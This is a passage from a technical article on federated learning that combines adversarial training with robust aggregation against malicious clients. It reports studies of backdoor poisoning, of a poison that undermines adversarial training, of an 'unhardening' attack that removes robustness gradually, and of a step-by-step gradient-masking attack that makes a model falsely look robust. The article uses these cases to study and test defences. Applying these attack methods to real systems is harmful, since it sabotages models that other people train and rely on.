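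The stickers also affected other backdoor defences. Two methods that look for poisoned examples in the network's internal activity did much worse on adversarially trained models. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, did better on them. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it left an attack success rate of 1.2 per cent in the adversarially trained model and 39.3 per cent in the ordinary one. Some of the difference in these comparisons may come from the labels, because the ordinary models had learned from wrongly labelled images and the adversarially trained models from correctly labelled ones.

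### How much of the trigger training can destroy

Comparing the trigger with the changes used in training explains the results. PGD alters every pixel a little, so it disrupts a faint pattern spread across the image but leaves a small, strong patch visible. Spatial adversarial training moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. Gao and colleagues suggest that this distorts a small patch enough to make it useless as a signal. With a small limit on these movements, the backdoor success rate for a checkerboard patch fell to about zero, while clean accuracy was 85 per cent. The same kind of training left the Hello Kitty backdoor working about 80 per cent of the time.

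PGD training can work against a backdoor even when the trigger changes some pixels by more than the training limit. Blending in the Hello Kitty picture at 10 per cent opacity can change a pixel by up to 25 of 255 brightness levels, yet PGD with a limit of 4 almost eliminated that backdoor. Random noise that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount left the backdoor working 57 per cent of the time, so training on the most harmful changes matters, as well as how large the changes are.

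Raising the PGD limit does not reliably defend against patches. In the 2023 journal version of their study, Gao and colleagues report that the checkerboard patch became more effective as the limit rose to 12/255, where it succeeded every time. At 16/255 its success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70 per cent. Weng and colleagues still found 100 per cent success at 16/255. The results may conflict because Weng and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, ten times as much as Gao and colleagues, although the networks and triggers also differed.

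Because the defender rarely knows the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined PGD with spatial changes. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by about 20 points, and one trigger, a random pattern covering the whole image, still worked 23 per cent of the time.

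They also designed an attack for an adversary who knows that the defender uses adversarial training. It succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time against a PGD-trained model. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack never exceeded 49 per cent against ordinary training, where simple triggers routinely reach 100 per cent. The researchers attribute the attack's failure to the difficulty of the optimisation, so a better attack might do considerably more damage.

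### Poisons built to defeat adversarial training

An attacker can also try to weaken the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to produce. The poison in the 2022 paper by Tao and colleagues makes training images slightly easier to classify, so that the model relies on features it should have learned to ignore.

In the earlier example, the attacker adds 0.02 to each weak feature in the direction of the correct class, raising its average from 0.01 to 0.03. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 can only push it back down to 0.01, so the feature still looks useful. The model keeps all 30,000 weak features, and on unpoisoned inputs an attacker can reverse them as easily as in an ordinary model. A training limit of 0.03 would bring each feature's average down to zero. Tao and colleagues prove that, for any data, a training limit of twice the attacker's is enough.

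In a test on CIFAR-10, the poison altered every training image by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.0 to 35.4 per cent, but clean accuracy rose from 82.2 to 88.1 per cent, so an operator who tracked only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement. Raising the training limit to 14/255 restored robust accuracy to 48.6 per cent but lowered clean accuracy to 80.0 per cent.

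### The cost in accuracy

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a theoretical account of when a close relative of adversarial training weakens poisons. For a small limit $\epsilon$ on the length of the change,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;\ell(w;\,x,\,y)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell(w;\,x,\,y)\rVert$$

so adversarial training roughly adds a penalty on the length of the input gradient. Granziol penalises the square of that length, which is easier to analyse.

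The theory uses kernel ridge regression, a mathematical stand-in for very wide neural networks that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. Suppose the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical, wrongly labelled examples to a training set of $n$. Their effect on a triggered input, as a share of the maximum possible, is about

$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ordinary penalty on complex models. If $n\lambda$ is 100, ten poisoned examples have 9 per cent of the maximum effect, a hundred have 50 per cent and a thousand have 91 per cent. The gradient penalty weakens the poison by making the model less sensitive in the few input directions on which the trigger depends.

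Granziol proves that a stronger penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely, and calls the resulting trade-off unavoidable. The proof concerns training data, and a looser fit does not necessarily lower accuracy on new inputs. Experiments with deep networks provide evidence that it does. With 2 per cent of the images poisoned and 90 passes over the data, a tenfold increase in the penalty lowered backdoor success from 82.1 to 6.6 per cent and clean accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

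Training for 450 passes with the strong penalty raised accuracy to 79.1 per cent, but the backdoor then worked 70.7 per cent of the time. A weaker penalty with 90 passes had given almost the same figures, 79.2 and 72.0 per cent. Longer training therefore recovered accuracy mostly by giving up protection. A defender who tunes the penalty on a short run may find that the backdoor works again in the final model.

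These results do not contradict the sticker experiments, in which the images with stickers had correct labels. Granziol analyses poisoned examples with wrong labels, which the model has to fit even though similar clean images are labelled differently.

### Clients that poison only their data

In all of these studies the defender ran the training, so poisoned examples went through the same procedure as clean ones. The same is true in a federated system only if malicious clients run the prescribed program. That is realistic when an attacker changes the data but not the training software, for example by tampering with a hospital's image archive or putting stickers on objects that phones will photograph.

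In the main CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, malicious clients poisoned about 3 per cent of all the examples, assuming that clients held equal amounts of data. This falls within the 0.5 to 30 per cent covered by the studies of centralised training. Those studies mainly showed that the protection depends on the trigger and that PGD can make stickers on correctly labelled images more dangerous, and it is reasonable to expect the same in federated learning.

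The result could be different, though, if only one client has the poison. The faint X failed because clean 7s and poisoned 7s competed in the same training run. A malicious client may hold no clean 7s, so its model can learn the X without that conflict. Its error on altered training images may then stay low, and the warning sign that Manoj and Blum found would be missing on that client.

Honest clients might weaken a backdoor by training on adversarial images. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran an ordinary untargeted adversarial attack on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The models assigned most of the altered images to the backdoor's target class, and the images' internal features resembled those of images with the trigger. In a clean model, the altered images were spread almost evenly over the classes. Fine-tuning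 on such images with their correct labels therefore works much like fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, and it gradually erases the backdoor.

An honest client that runs PGD on a backdoored global model may also repair it without knowing that a backdoor exists. But Niu and colleagues repaired a finished model, whereas in federated training malicious clients can plant the backdoor again in later rounds. Uneven data would weaken the repair further, since it makes federated adversarial training much less effective.

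Poison that makes images easier to classify has to alter most of the training data to work. When Tao and colleagues left 80 per cent of the images clean, robust accuracy under PGD was 50.6 per cent, the same as with no poison, and with 60 per cent clean it was still 49.2 per cent. A minority of clients with ordinary amounts of data could therefore probably do little harm this way. The guarantee in *Better Safe Than Sorry* does not cover label flipping, because it assumes correct labels. If a 7 is labelled as a 1, running PGD on it trains the model to classify slightly altered versions of that image as a 1 too.

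### Clients that write their own updates

None of this protection extends to a Byzantine client that controls its own software. The theorems apply to a model trained to minimise the worst-case loss over a whole dataset, including any poisoned examples. A Byzantine client can skip PGD and send a forged update that was not computed from any dataset.

Such a client also avoids the limits that weaken some data poisoning. It can train normally on triggered images and enlarge its update, so its influence no longer depends on its share of the data. It can also weaken the model's robustness directly. Or it can run PGD properly and add a sticker backdoor, so the merged model still does well on tests with adversarial examples.

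One theoretical result links adversarial examples to federated backdoors. Manoj and Blum describe earlier work showing that, if a model has adversarial examples, an attacker can plant a backdoor that affects only rare inputs. This does not show that removing adversarial examples would prevent such backdoors, because they may also be possible under other conditions.

The defender needs to know whether attackers can change the training program or only the data. If they can change only the data, adversarial training may protect against poisoning, provided its changes to the inputs can destroy the likely triggers. For small patches, those changes need to include spatial ones as well as PGD. If attackers can change the program, the defender should assume that adversarial training gives no protection against poisoning and rely on the server to limit the effect of each update.

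## Running both defences in one system

A federated system can run both defences at once because adversarial training happens on the clients and robust aggregation happens on the server. When all clients are honest and hold similar data, adding robust aggregation does not necessarily reduce robust accuracy. Malicious clients can greatly reduce robust accuracy with little change in clean accuracy. In one experiment, five malicious clients out of 40 reduced robust accuracy to about 1 per cent, but the model still classified ordinary photographs as well as before.

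### The combined procedure

One round of the combined system has five steps:

1. The server sends the chosen clients the current model and the settings for adversarial training, such as the limit on input changes, the number of PGD steps and the share of each batch to alter.
2. Each honest client runs PGD against its own copy of the model, trains on the altered and unaltered examples, and returns its update. A malicious client returns whatever it likes.
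3. The server merges the updates with a robust rule such as the median or the trimmed mean.
4. The server adds the merged update to the model.
5. The server measures the new model's clean and robust accuracy. If either has dropped sharply, the operator can go back to an earlier version.

The fifth step is easy to leave out, because ordinary federated training works without it. It needs labelled examples, which the server does not normally hold. Clients could run the test on their own data and report the results, but malicious clients could lie. The third step requires the server to see individual updates, so the combined system also conflicts with secure aggregation.

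Kairouz, Avent and colleagues suggested in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that combining adversarial training with defences such as robust aggregation might counter attackers who act both during and after training, though they called this line of work speculative. Zizzo and colleagues tried the combination the following year and called it an open question whether the two kinds of robustness could coexist. Only a few papers have followed, including *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), which considers how to secure adversarial training against malicious clients.

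Much research still deals with one attack at a time. Xiong and colleagues, for example, defend only against altered inputs. They argue that research on poisoning assumes the attacker controls too many clients, since 10 to 25 per cent of clients might mean over 10 million Gboard users. Their argument is reasonable for phones but not for a small consortium.

### Why the defences can conflict

Robust aggregation works best when honest updates are close together. The measure introduced by Allouah and colleagues bounds the squared error of the merged update by $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. If the honest updates double their distance from their average, their variance quadruples, and so does the bound. In the earlier example with seven clients, the trimmed mean's bound would rise from 0.082 to 0.33. The coefficient $\kappa$ stays the same, so an operator who compares rules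 by $\kappa$ alone would not notice the change.

That bound describes the worst case, but attackers can also exploit a wider spread. In "A little is enough", malicious clients set their distance from the honest average in standard deviations. If the standard deviation doubles, they can send values twice as far from that average without looking more unusual.

Adversarial training probably widens the spread when data is uneven, since stronger attacks in training make the clients' models drift further apart, as described above. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* measures this drift as the distance between a client's parameters after local training and those of the merged model. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) reports that adversarial training on uneven data takes much longer to converge than ordinary training,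 and attributes the slowness to drift. Slow convergence is also a security problem, because it gives attackers more rounds in which to send poisoned updates.

Qi and colleagues observed that such a spread can hide an attacker. They simulated 15 clients with uneven data, one of which flipped its labels. After ten passes of local adversarial training, they compressed each client's parameters to three dimensions and plotted them. Some honest clients had drifted well away from the rest, and the malicious client lay among these outliers. Merging only the clients that stayed close together gave higher clean and robust accuracy than merging all 15, but it also discards honest clients with unusual data.

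These observations support the mechanism but do not fully measure it. Drift is an absolute distance, and adversarial training might lengthen all updates, including their average. If the spread and the average both doubled, the attackers' push would be no larger relative to the honest clients' progress. The ratio of the spread to the length of the average honest update would be more informative, but no published comparison of adversarial and ordinary training seems to report it. The drift measurements also come from runs in which every client was honest.

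Reducing the drift can ease the conflict. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* proposes Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), in which each client reports its loss on adversarial examples and the server gives more weight to the clients with the lowest losses. In one set of tests, the favoured fifth of the clients got 1.2 times the weight of the others. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, SFAT raised clean accuracy from 58.1 to 63.4 per cent and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 32.6 to 37.1 per cent. Drift was also lower in the later rounds. Favouring the clients with the highest losses instead made the model worse.

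SFAT alone does not defend against malicious clients. It computes a weighted average, which a single Byzantine client can control, and a client could also gain weight by falsely reporting a low loss. A server could first filter the updates with a robust rule and then apply SFAT's weights to the rest, but this would need testing.

### When only some clients train adversarially

PGD multiplies the work of training, so an operator may let slower devices train in the ordinary way. Honest updates then fall into two groups. Suppose a share $p$ of the honest clients trains adversarially, each group has variance $\sigma^2$ for some parameter, and the two groups' averages are $D$ apart. The variance over all honest clients is

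$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)D^2$$

If 15 of 40 clients train adversarially with PGD, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.23. When the averages are two standard deviations apart, the second term is $0.94\sigma^2$, so the variance and the bound on the squared error both nearly double. For a given gap between the averages, the increase is largest when exactly half the clients use PGD.

The rule may also discard what the better-equipped clients have learned. For example, a parameter might matter only for resisting altered inputs, so that the 15 clients that run PGD send 1.0 for it and the other 25 send 0. The plain average is 0.375. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end gives 0.36, which keeps nearly all of the 15 clients' contribution. The median is 0, so the model learns nothing from them, just as it learned nothing from the three hospitals that treated a rare disease.

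In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of distributing altered examples among 40 clients on CIFAR-10. In the first, every client altered 40 per cent of its training data. In the second, only 15 clients could produce altered examples, but the total number of altered examples stayed about the same. Robust accuracy was lower in the second, by 14 per cent with the trimmed mean and by 20 per cent with the median.

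The median lost more, as expected from the arithmetic, but far less than in the example, so the two groups' updates probably overlap on most parameters. Some of the loss may come from the unequal arrangement, which could also cause a loss under plain averaging.

These results suggest that an operator with a fixed amount of computation does better when every client alters a moderate share of its data than when a few clients alter all of theirs. If some devices cannot run PGD at all, the median is riskier than it appears in tests where every client does the same work.

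### Trimmed mean and Bulyan with 51 clients

Zizzo and colleagues ran both defences on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in the same 51-client setup as their simplest tests. Honest clients altered half the images in each batch of 64 and sent an update after every batch. The malicious clients used the "A little is enough" attack.

| Data | Rule | Malicious clients | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
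| MNIST | Plain average | 0 | 99.09% | 90.92% |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 0 | 99.03% | 92.82% |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 24 | 93.98% | 46.20% |
| MNIST | Bulyan | 0 | 99.06% | 92.71% |
| MNIST | Bulyan | 12 | 96.57% | 79.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain average | 0 | 88.67% | 69.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 0 | 85.07% | 69.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 24 | 70.02% | 50.54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 0 | 88.94% | 69.97% |
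| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 12 | 78.09% | 60.09% |

Without attackers, neither rule noticeably reduced robust accuracy, and on MNIST both did slightly better than the plain average. This is the best evidence that the two defences can coexist. However, the clients had similar data and did equal work, so their updates differed mainly because each client had drawn a different batch. The experiment therefore did not test the conditions most likely to cause a conflict.

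On MNIST, the attack on the trimmed mean halved robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by only five points. An operator who tracked only clean accuracy would have seen a model that still classified 94 per cent of digits correctly, and might have blamed the small drop on the defences. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and robust accuracy by 18.5, so the damage would have been obvious. The difference may arise because MNIST is easy. Unaltered digits lie far from the model's decision boundary, so even a damaged model classifies them correctly, whereas altered digits lie close to it.

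The figures also make the defences look better than they are, because Zizzo and colleagues recorded each run when its robust accuracy was highest. With the trimmed mean on MNIST, robust accuracy dropped quickly after reaching 46.2 per cent, so an operator who let training continue would have ended up with a weaker model.

Bulyan appears to be the better rule, but its comparison with the trimmed mean is unequal. The researchers used as many attackers as each rule is designed to withstand, 24 for the trimmed mean and 12 for Bulyan. They also set the malicious values 1.5 standard deviations from the honest average when attacking the trimmed mean, but only one standard deviation away when attacking Bulyan.

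The trimmed mean depends heavily on the number of attackers. The version in these tests averages the $n-2f$ values closest to the median, which leaves three of the 51 values when there are $f=24$ attackers. If the 27 honest values for a parameter follow a normal curve, about two of them typically lie beyond the malicious value. The sorted list then has two honest values, 24 identical malicious ones and 25 more honest ones. The median is the 26th value, which is malicious, and so are the three values closest to it, so the server's average is exactly the value the attackers sent.

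With 12 attackers sending the same value, the median would instead be the 14th of 39 honest values, about 0.4 standard deviations from the honest average. The theoretical bound is also much tighter with fewer attackers. For the standard trimmed mean with 51 clients, $\kappa$ falls from 432 with 24 attackers to 3.9 with 12. The 46.2 per cent is therefore a result for a rule at the limit of its tolerance. Choosing between the two rules would require testing both with 12 attackers.

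It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from combining the defences. Measuring this would have required running the same attack on ordinary federated training and comparing the spread of the honest updates. The attack on Krum was different, using malicious clients to make a fragile model look robust under standard PGD.

### An attack on robustness itself

The attack in "A little is enough" damages a model generally. Kim and colleagues designed an attack, adversarial robustness unhardening, that removes only the model's resistance to altered inputs. A client can use it to weaken a model during training in order to exploit it afterwards.

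The malicious clients steer the shared model towards one that has not had adversarial training. Such a model is accurate on unaltered inputs, so the change does not harm ordinary use. Anyone who can run PGD on the model can then fool it. Unlike a normal backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, and the attacker does not have to choose the wrong answers in advance.

The table shows the effect of one malicious client in one round. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The trimmed mean dropped 5 per cent of the values at each end.

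| Data | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Attack on plain average | Attack on trimmed mean | Attack on median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% / 0.6% | 80.5% / 42.7% | 85.0% / 0.4% | 81.1% / 42.3% | 80.9% / 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.9% / 0.7% | 41.5% / 10.6% | 38.9% / 0.4% | 41.7% / 9.9% | 41.9% / 9.3% |
| CelebA | 80.1% / 0.0% | 80.9% / 51.6% | 82.2% / 0.1% | 79.6% / 46.5% | 78.6% / 48.1% |
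| Fake news | 78.2% / 5.0% | 72.8% / 38.0% | 78.6% / 5.6% | 69.7% / 36.9% | 67.0% / 38.6% |

With plain averaging, one client erased all the robustness gained from adversarial training in a single round. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points at the same time, which would have looked to the operator like an improvement. An unexplained jump in clean accuracy during adversarial training is therefore a reason to measure robust accuracy immediately.

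In the test with plain averaging, the researchers gave the attacker a non-robust model as a target. A real attacker would not start with one, but the researchers showed that a few colluding clients can obtain one themselves.

The trimmed mean and the median stopped most of the damage from the one-off attack. A client must send a very large update to outweigh all the others and replace the model in one round, but both rules discard very large values.

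Malicious clients can avoid this by spreading the change over many rounds. Kim and colleagues found that most layers of a robust model and an ordinary one produced nearly identical outputs for the same input, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Robustness declined gradually as they shifted the parameters step by step from the robust model to the ordinary one. An attacker can therefore move the robust model towards a nearby ordinary one with updates of unremarkable size.

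The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of the repeated attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 78 and 83 per cent in every case. The hybrid rule in the last column applies the median to some layers and the trimmed mean to the others.

| Malicious clients among 40 | Values dropped at each end | Robust accuracy, trimmed mean | Robust accuracy, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
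| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

In all four tests, the server dropped fewer values at each end than there were attackers. For example, with five attackers and two values dropped at each end, three malicious values could remain in the average for each parameter. The trimmed mean has no guarantee in that case, so these results mostly show how much harm underestimating $f$ can do. The tests in which the server dropped almost enough values went better, but the attack in those tests was also somewhat weaker.

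A harder test would have the trimmed mean drop at least as many values at each end as there are attackers. Dropping many values may not be enough either, because on CIFAR-100 a gentler attack helped the malicious clients get past a server that dropped eight at each end.

The median held up much better than the trimmed mean. It failed only when more than 20 of the 40 clients were malicious, though its robustness fell slightly even with fewer malicious clients. The median of 40 values is itself a trimmed mean that drops 19 values from each end and averages the middle two, so much of its advantage may come from trimming so many values.

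The test's starting point also favoured the median, because until the attack began the clients had trained the model adversarially with plain averaging and no malicious updates. The median had to preserve existing robustness, which is easier than building it under attack. With unequal devices, the median also reduced robustness more than the trimmed mean did.

Kim and colleagues also tested label flipping and random updates against the trimmed mean, and both reduced robust accuracy less than the new attack did. These two attacks also lower clean accuracy, which moves their updates further from the honest ones and makes them easier to filter out. A defence tested only against attacks like these could still fail against malicious clients that keep clean accuracy high.

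### The hybrid rule and its privacy claim

Robust and ordinary models differ strongly in only a few layers, so under the hybrid rule the server applies the median to five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean to the rest. In the four tests above, this raised robust accuracy by 7 to 12 points. Even the best result, 23.7 per cent, is only a little over half the model's robust accuracy before the attack.

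Kim and colleagues recommend the hybrid mainly for privacy. They treat the trimmed mean, like plain averaging, as a linear function of the updates that the server can compute without inspecting individual clients, and say that using the median on fewer layers exposes less. But the trimmed mean is not linear, and the server has to sort clients' individual values to compute it, just as it does for the median. A server that can run the hybrid could therefore run the median on every layer without needing access to any more client data.

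A better argument for the hybrid is that it might lose less of what a minority of clients has learned, because the trimmed mean keeps most values in 16 of the 21 layers. That could matter if only some devices can run PGD. Operators would first have to compare a robust version of their network with an ordinary one to find out which layers matter.

Attackers make up 12.5 to 25 per cent of clients in these tests, which is plausible for a consortium but high for a phone network. The one-off attack is the greater worry for phones, because a single client can carry it out if the server uses plain averaging and doesn't limit the size of updates. Limiting each client's influence would remove most of that danger, even where the operator cannot use the median.

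### Lorica with one or two attackers

Lorica, which trains small added matrices and lets each client keep its own classifier, also has a filter for malicious clients. The server groups clients with similar updates and takes the median update of each group. It then excludes clients whose updates are unusually far from their group's median and gives more weight to those with close neighbours. Grouping is meant to protect honest clients with unusual data, whose updates may look like outliers among all clients but not among similar ones.

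Qi and colleagues tested the filter with 15 clients, of which 5 to 15 per cent were malicious. Some attackers flipped their labels and others sent false updates. Lorica had higher clean and robust accuracy than Sylva, its predecessor, even when the researchers added the median or the trimmed mean to Sylva. Sylva's accuracy also fell more as the share of attackers grew. But Lorica was already about two points ahead when all clients were honest, so the filter does not account for the whole gap.

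Among 15 clients, 5 to 15 per cent is one or two attackers, a level at which the simple rules already have reasonable guarantees. The trimmed mean's $\kappa$ is 0.5 with one attacker and 1.3 with two, so its error is at most about 0.7 or 1.1 standard deviations of the honest updates, respectively. The test therefore provides little evidence about a consortium in which a third of the members are malicious.

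So few attackers also provide only a weak test of the grouping. If the server splits 15 clients into several groups, two colluding attackers could form a majority in a group of three and set its median. Attackers chosen at random would rarely end up in the same small group, but real attackers could deliberately send similar updates to be grouped together.

Neither attack was designed to remove robustness while preserving clean accuracy. Lorica's structure might offer some protection against such an attack, because malicious clients can influence only the shared matrices, not the honest clients' classifiers. But clients also use the shared matrices to combine what they have learned about resisting altered inputs, so an attacker could target robustness through them.

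### What the convergence proofs cover

No published proof seems to show that a system running both defences produces a model that resists altered inputs even when some clients send arbitrary updates. The closest proofs concern min-max problems, such as adversarial training, in which training minimises a loss that an opponent tries to maximise.

*Distributed Statistical Min-Max Learning in the Presence of Byzantine Agents* (2022) was the first to study min-max problems with Byzantine participants. Its guarantee requires many clients, identical data distributions and a malicious share below one sixteenth, so it does not hold with even one attacker among ten hospitals. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) relaxes several of these limits, allowing any malicious share below one half and clients whose data differs.

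Their analysis combines the model's parameters and the opponent's choices into one list of variables $z$, with the solution at $z^*$. If honest clients compute exact gradients and the step size $\gamma$ is small, the distance to the solution after $T$ steps satisfies roughly

$$\lVert z_T-z^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{2}\Big)^{T}\lVert z_0-z^*\rVert^2+\frac{12\,c\,\rho\,\zeta^2}{\mu^2}$$

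where $\rho$ is the largest malicious share allowed, $c$ depends on the aggregation rule, $\zeta^2$ limits how much honest clients' gradients differ from their average, and $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls towards the solution. The first term shrinks with more training but the second does not. Doubling $\zeta$ quadruples the second term, so the spread of honest clients limits accuracy here just as it does in ordinary robust aggregation. In its dependence on $\zeta$, this limit matches a known lower bound.

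The theorem assumes that training has a single solution and always pulls the model towards it, more strongly the further away the model is. This does not generally hold for deep networks. The result also concerns the model's distance from a solution of the training problem, not the share of altered images it would classify correctly.

The experiment that accompanies the proof is further from adversarial training than it first appears. Tupitsa and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, and solved

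$$\min_{w}\ \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w;\,x_i+v,\,y_i)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

Training adds the same change $v$ to every image, with a penalty to keep it small, whereas the usual form of adversarial training finds a separate worst change $\delta_i$ for each image $x_i$. A pattern shared by all the digits is a much weaker attack than one tailored to a particular digit, so a network can learn to ignore the shared pattern and still fail under PGD. The results include the error on validation images under four poisoning attacks but do not include robust accuracy.

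The method that did best in that experiment relies on spot checks. In each step, the server asks randomly chosen clients to repeat other clients' previous calculations. If two results disagree, the server removes both clients, at least one of which is malicious. But a client can repeat another's calculation only if it has the same data, and in federated learning the data stays with its owner. Spot checks therefore suit a data centre where all the machines share one dataset.

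Qi and colleagues give a convergence theorem for Lorica that covers adversarial training with Byzantine clients. The theorem assumes that the server's filtered update equals the honest clients' average update in expectation, so the malicious updates that pass the filter must cancel out over time. Attackers who push in the same direction every round break this assumption, so the theorem excludes the kind of attacks against which a guarantee is most needed. In the example with seven clients, a malicious update of 0.86 that passes the filter lowers a plain average of the remaining updates from 1.1 to about 1.07 every round.

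One could also treat each client's worst-case loss as an ordinary loss and apply the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, which limits the final gradient to $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that vanishes with training. $G$ would then measure how far the honest clients' adversarial gradients differ, so a wider spread would directly loosen the bound.

For this to work, the worst-case loss would have to be smooth, meaning that its gradient never jumps. In a deep network, the gradient can jump when a small change in the parameters makes a different alteration of the input the most harmful one. Clients would also have to find the worst alteration exactly, but PGD only approximates it. Even if both conditions were met, a small gradient would mean only that small changes to the parameters would barely improve the worst-case loss. The loss could still be high, and the model could still misclassify most altered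 inputs.

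## Testing whether the combined system is robust

A defender who runs both defences needs to measure the trained model's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under several attacks, and its backdoor success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's class. The defender should measure all three twice, once after training with only honest clients and once after training with malicious ones. Even then, a high robust accuracy can be misleading, because malicious clients can make the model pass the standard test without making it resist altered inputs.

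### Four conditions

Poisoning and altered inputs can each be present or absent, which gives four conditions. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for each from Kim and colleagues' unhardening attack, in which one malicious client attacked plain averaging in a single round.

| | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy on inputs altered by PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All clients honest | 80.5% | 42.7% |
| One malicious client | 85.0% | 0.4% |

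A single client can remove all of the system's robustness, but a team that tests only for poisoning or only for adversarial examples would still approve it. The first team would compare the two figures in the first column and find that accuracy went up. The second would train with honest clients and get 42.7 per cent, a normal result for this dataset.

Triggered inputs need a third column, since PGD may not find the trigger, as the sticker backdoors of Weng and colleagues showed.

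### How gradient masking deceived a defender

PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In gradient masking, that gradient is useless, so PGD fails and the model looks robust even though other altered inputs can still cause errors. Zizzo and colleagues deliberately produced gradient masking in a federated system that used Krum, the rule that picks the single update with the closest neighbours.

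Their malicious clients used defensive distillation, an old defence that is known to fail against informed attackers. It depends on a temperature $T$, by which the model divides its class scores $z_j$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The attack has four steps:

1. A malicious client trains the global model on its own data with $T=100$.
2. It uses the result to relabel that data with probabilities instead of single classes.
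3. It starts again from the global model and trains a second copy on the new labels, still with $T=100$.
4. It sends the second copy's update. Everyone else runs the model with $T=1$.

Training at a temperature of 100 makes the scores about 100 times larger than usual. Suppose the correct class's score is 500 higher than the next highest. With $T=1$, every other class has a probability of at most about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is $p_j-y_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so it is exactly zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of zero leaves every pixel unchanged.

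An attacker who knows about the trick divides the scores by 100. The lead falls to 5, the other class gets a probability of 0.7 per cent, and the gradient is usable again. The altered images also fool the model at $T=1$, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which one is highest.

In the experiment, 24 of the 51 clients were malicious, the most that Krum tolerates. When the malicious clients changed all the weights, their updates were too far from the honest ones for Krum to pick, so they retrained only the layer with the fewest weights. Krum does not average updates, so once it picked one of theirs, the masked weights reached the global model intact.

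| Data | Clients | Clean accuracy | Standard PGD | Transfer attack | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All honest | 97.41% | 81.82% | not reported | not reported |
| MNIST | 24 malicious | 88.42% | 81.99% | 12.64% | 0.29% |
| Fashion-MNIST | All honest | 85.49% | 70.02% | not reported | not reported |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24 malicious | 77.33% | 67.41% | 33.74% | 4.19% |

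On MNIST, the sabotaged model scored slightly higher under standard PGD than the honestly trained one, but it misclassified almost every altered image once the attacker restored the gradients. Clean accuracy fell by nine points, which could have been a warning, but an operator without an honest run for comparison might have blamed the drop on Krum or adversarial training.

The attack did not work against the trimmed mean or Bulyan, because averaging the values near the median disturbs the finely tuned weights. Zizzo and colleagues consider this a strong argument against Krum in systems that need robust accuracy. They tested Krum with the most malicious clients it can tolerate, so the attack may be harder with fewer, but this seems untested.

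### Checks that expose masking

In a transfer attack, the tester trains a separate model, runs PGD on it, and gives the altered images to the model under test, so the attack does not use the tested model's gradients. Transfer is normally weaker than a direct attack, as it was against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. In the Krum experiment it was stronger, with accuracy at 82 per cent under direct PGD and 13 per cent under transfer. Whenever transfer does more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack is not working properly.

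Rescaling takes less work because it needs no second model. The tester divides the scores by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the gradient and keeps the lowest robust accuracy. Rescaling should barely change the accuracy of an honestly trained model. The tester can also count the test images whose gradient is exactly zero, which should be rare. Attacking the difference between the two highest scores, without converting them to probabilities, also avoids the rounding problem.

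Adding steps and restarts reveals a different weakness, an attack that stopped too early, as in the first tests of the FE-MNIST models described above. The tester should increase both until accuracy under attack stops falling. The other checks are still needed because PGD makes no progress on a zero gradient, however many steps it takes.

Finally, the tester can raise the limit on input changes to half the brightness range. A working attack must succeed at that limit, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If accuracy stays higher, the attack is faulty.

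These checks catch known kinds of masking. An attacker who knows the checks can look for a kind they miss, so some researchers prefer to bound the model's behaviour mathematically.

### Rounds with a malicious majority

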